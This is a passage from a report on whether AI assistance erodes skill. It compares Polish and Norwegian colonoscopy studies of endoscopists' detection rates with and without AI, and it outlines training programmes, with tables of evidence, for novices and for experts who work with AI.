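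Before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

Other changes might explain the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and busier endoscopists may have found less. Sánchez adds that the patients or the season could have made a difference, since the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. The researchers were surprised that detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates. Regression to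 the mean would also produce that pattern, although it would not by itself lower the average across all the centres.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such fall in a study they had planned in advance, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

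| | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists (100–1,000 earlier procedures) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Experienced endoscopists performed no better with the software and not measurably worse after it was removed, but the confidence interval for the last phase still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They may also have paid the software little attention, in which case removing it would have had little effect.

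The two studies also measured different situations. In Poland the endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, and may have got used to waiting for it to highlight something. In Norway the endoscopists were no longer using AI at all, which may have given them time to return to their old habits. If so, the Polish result would reflect reduced vigilance more than lost skill, but neither study tested this.

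In the last phase, without the software, the inexperienced endoscopists as a group still had a higher detection rate than at the start, but mostly because those who had found the most polyps at the start did most of the procedures. If each person had returned to their original rate, the group's rate would have been 35.8%, almost exactly the actual figure. All seven found more polyps with the software and fewer once it was removed. They had learned to work with it, but not to find the same polyps without it. No trainees practised without AI over the same period, so it is unknown whether they would have learned more that way.

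### A programme for novices and one for experts

Novices and experts would need largely different training. Novices mainly need to build skill and to have something useful to do when they can't judge an answer, while experts need to know how their own accuracy compares with the AI's and to keep checking when errors become rare.

| Part of the programme | For | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Try the task alone before asking the AI | Novices | Partly tested: unrestricted help reduced learning in several randomised experiments, but few tested this rule |
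| Ask for hints and explanations, not solutions | Novices | Associated with better learning, but people chose how to work |
| Make the same simple checks every time, such as looking up every citation | Novices | Untested as training |
| Pass doubtful cases to someone with more expertise | Novices | Untested |
| Short lessons on where the current system fails | Experts | Tested on lay people; helped those already good at the task |
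| Deliberate AI errors during training | Experts | Tested with older automation; increased checking but did not make it complete |
| Compare one's own past answers with the AI's, by type of case | Experts | Untested as training |
| Regular work without AI | Experts | Untested; studies disagree on whether skill declines |
| A general course on how AI works | Both | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice; no comparison with untrained ones |

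Training that asks people to try a task without AI needs some way to enforce that rule. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a quarter still did after a stricter warning. These participants were paid strangers on an online platform, but a trainee with a deadline has at least as much reason to break the rule.

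People could keep encountering deliberate errors in their ordinary work after training, as long as someone removes the errors before the work goes out. In the earlier model of a rational reviewer, planting enough errors to raise the error rate from 2% to 5% would increase the share the expert investigates from 58% to 70%. The novice would still investigate fewer than 1%, so planted errors would help experts far more than novices.

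Comparing past answers would help someone like the tax adviser in the earlier example, who overestimated their own accuracy in unusual cases. The adviser has to use answers they recorded before seeing the AI's, and repeat the comparison when the AI changes.

A novice should move to the expert programme after passing a test without AI, whatever their job title or years of service. The test should include cases that the AI gets wrong, because the novice will have to catch those mistakes using their own knowledge.
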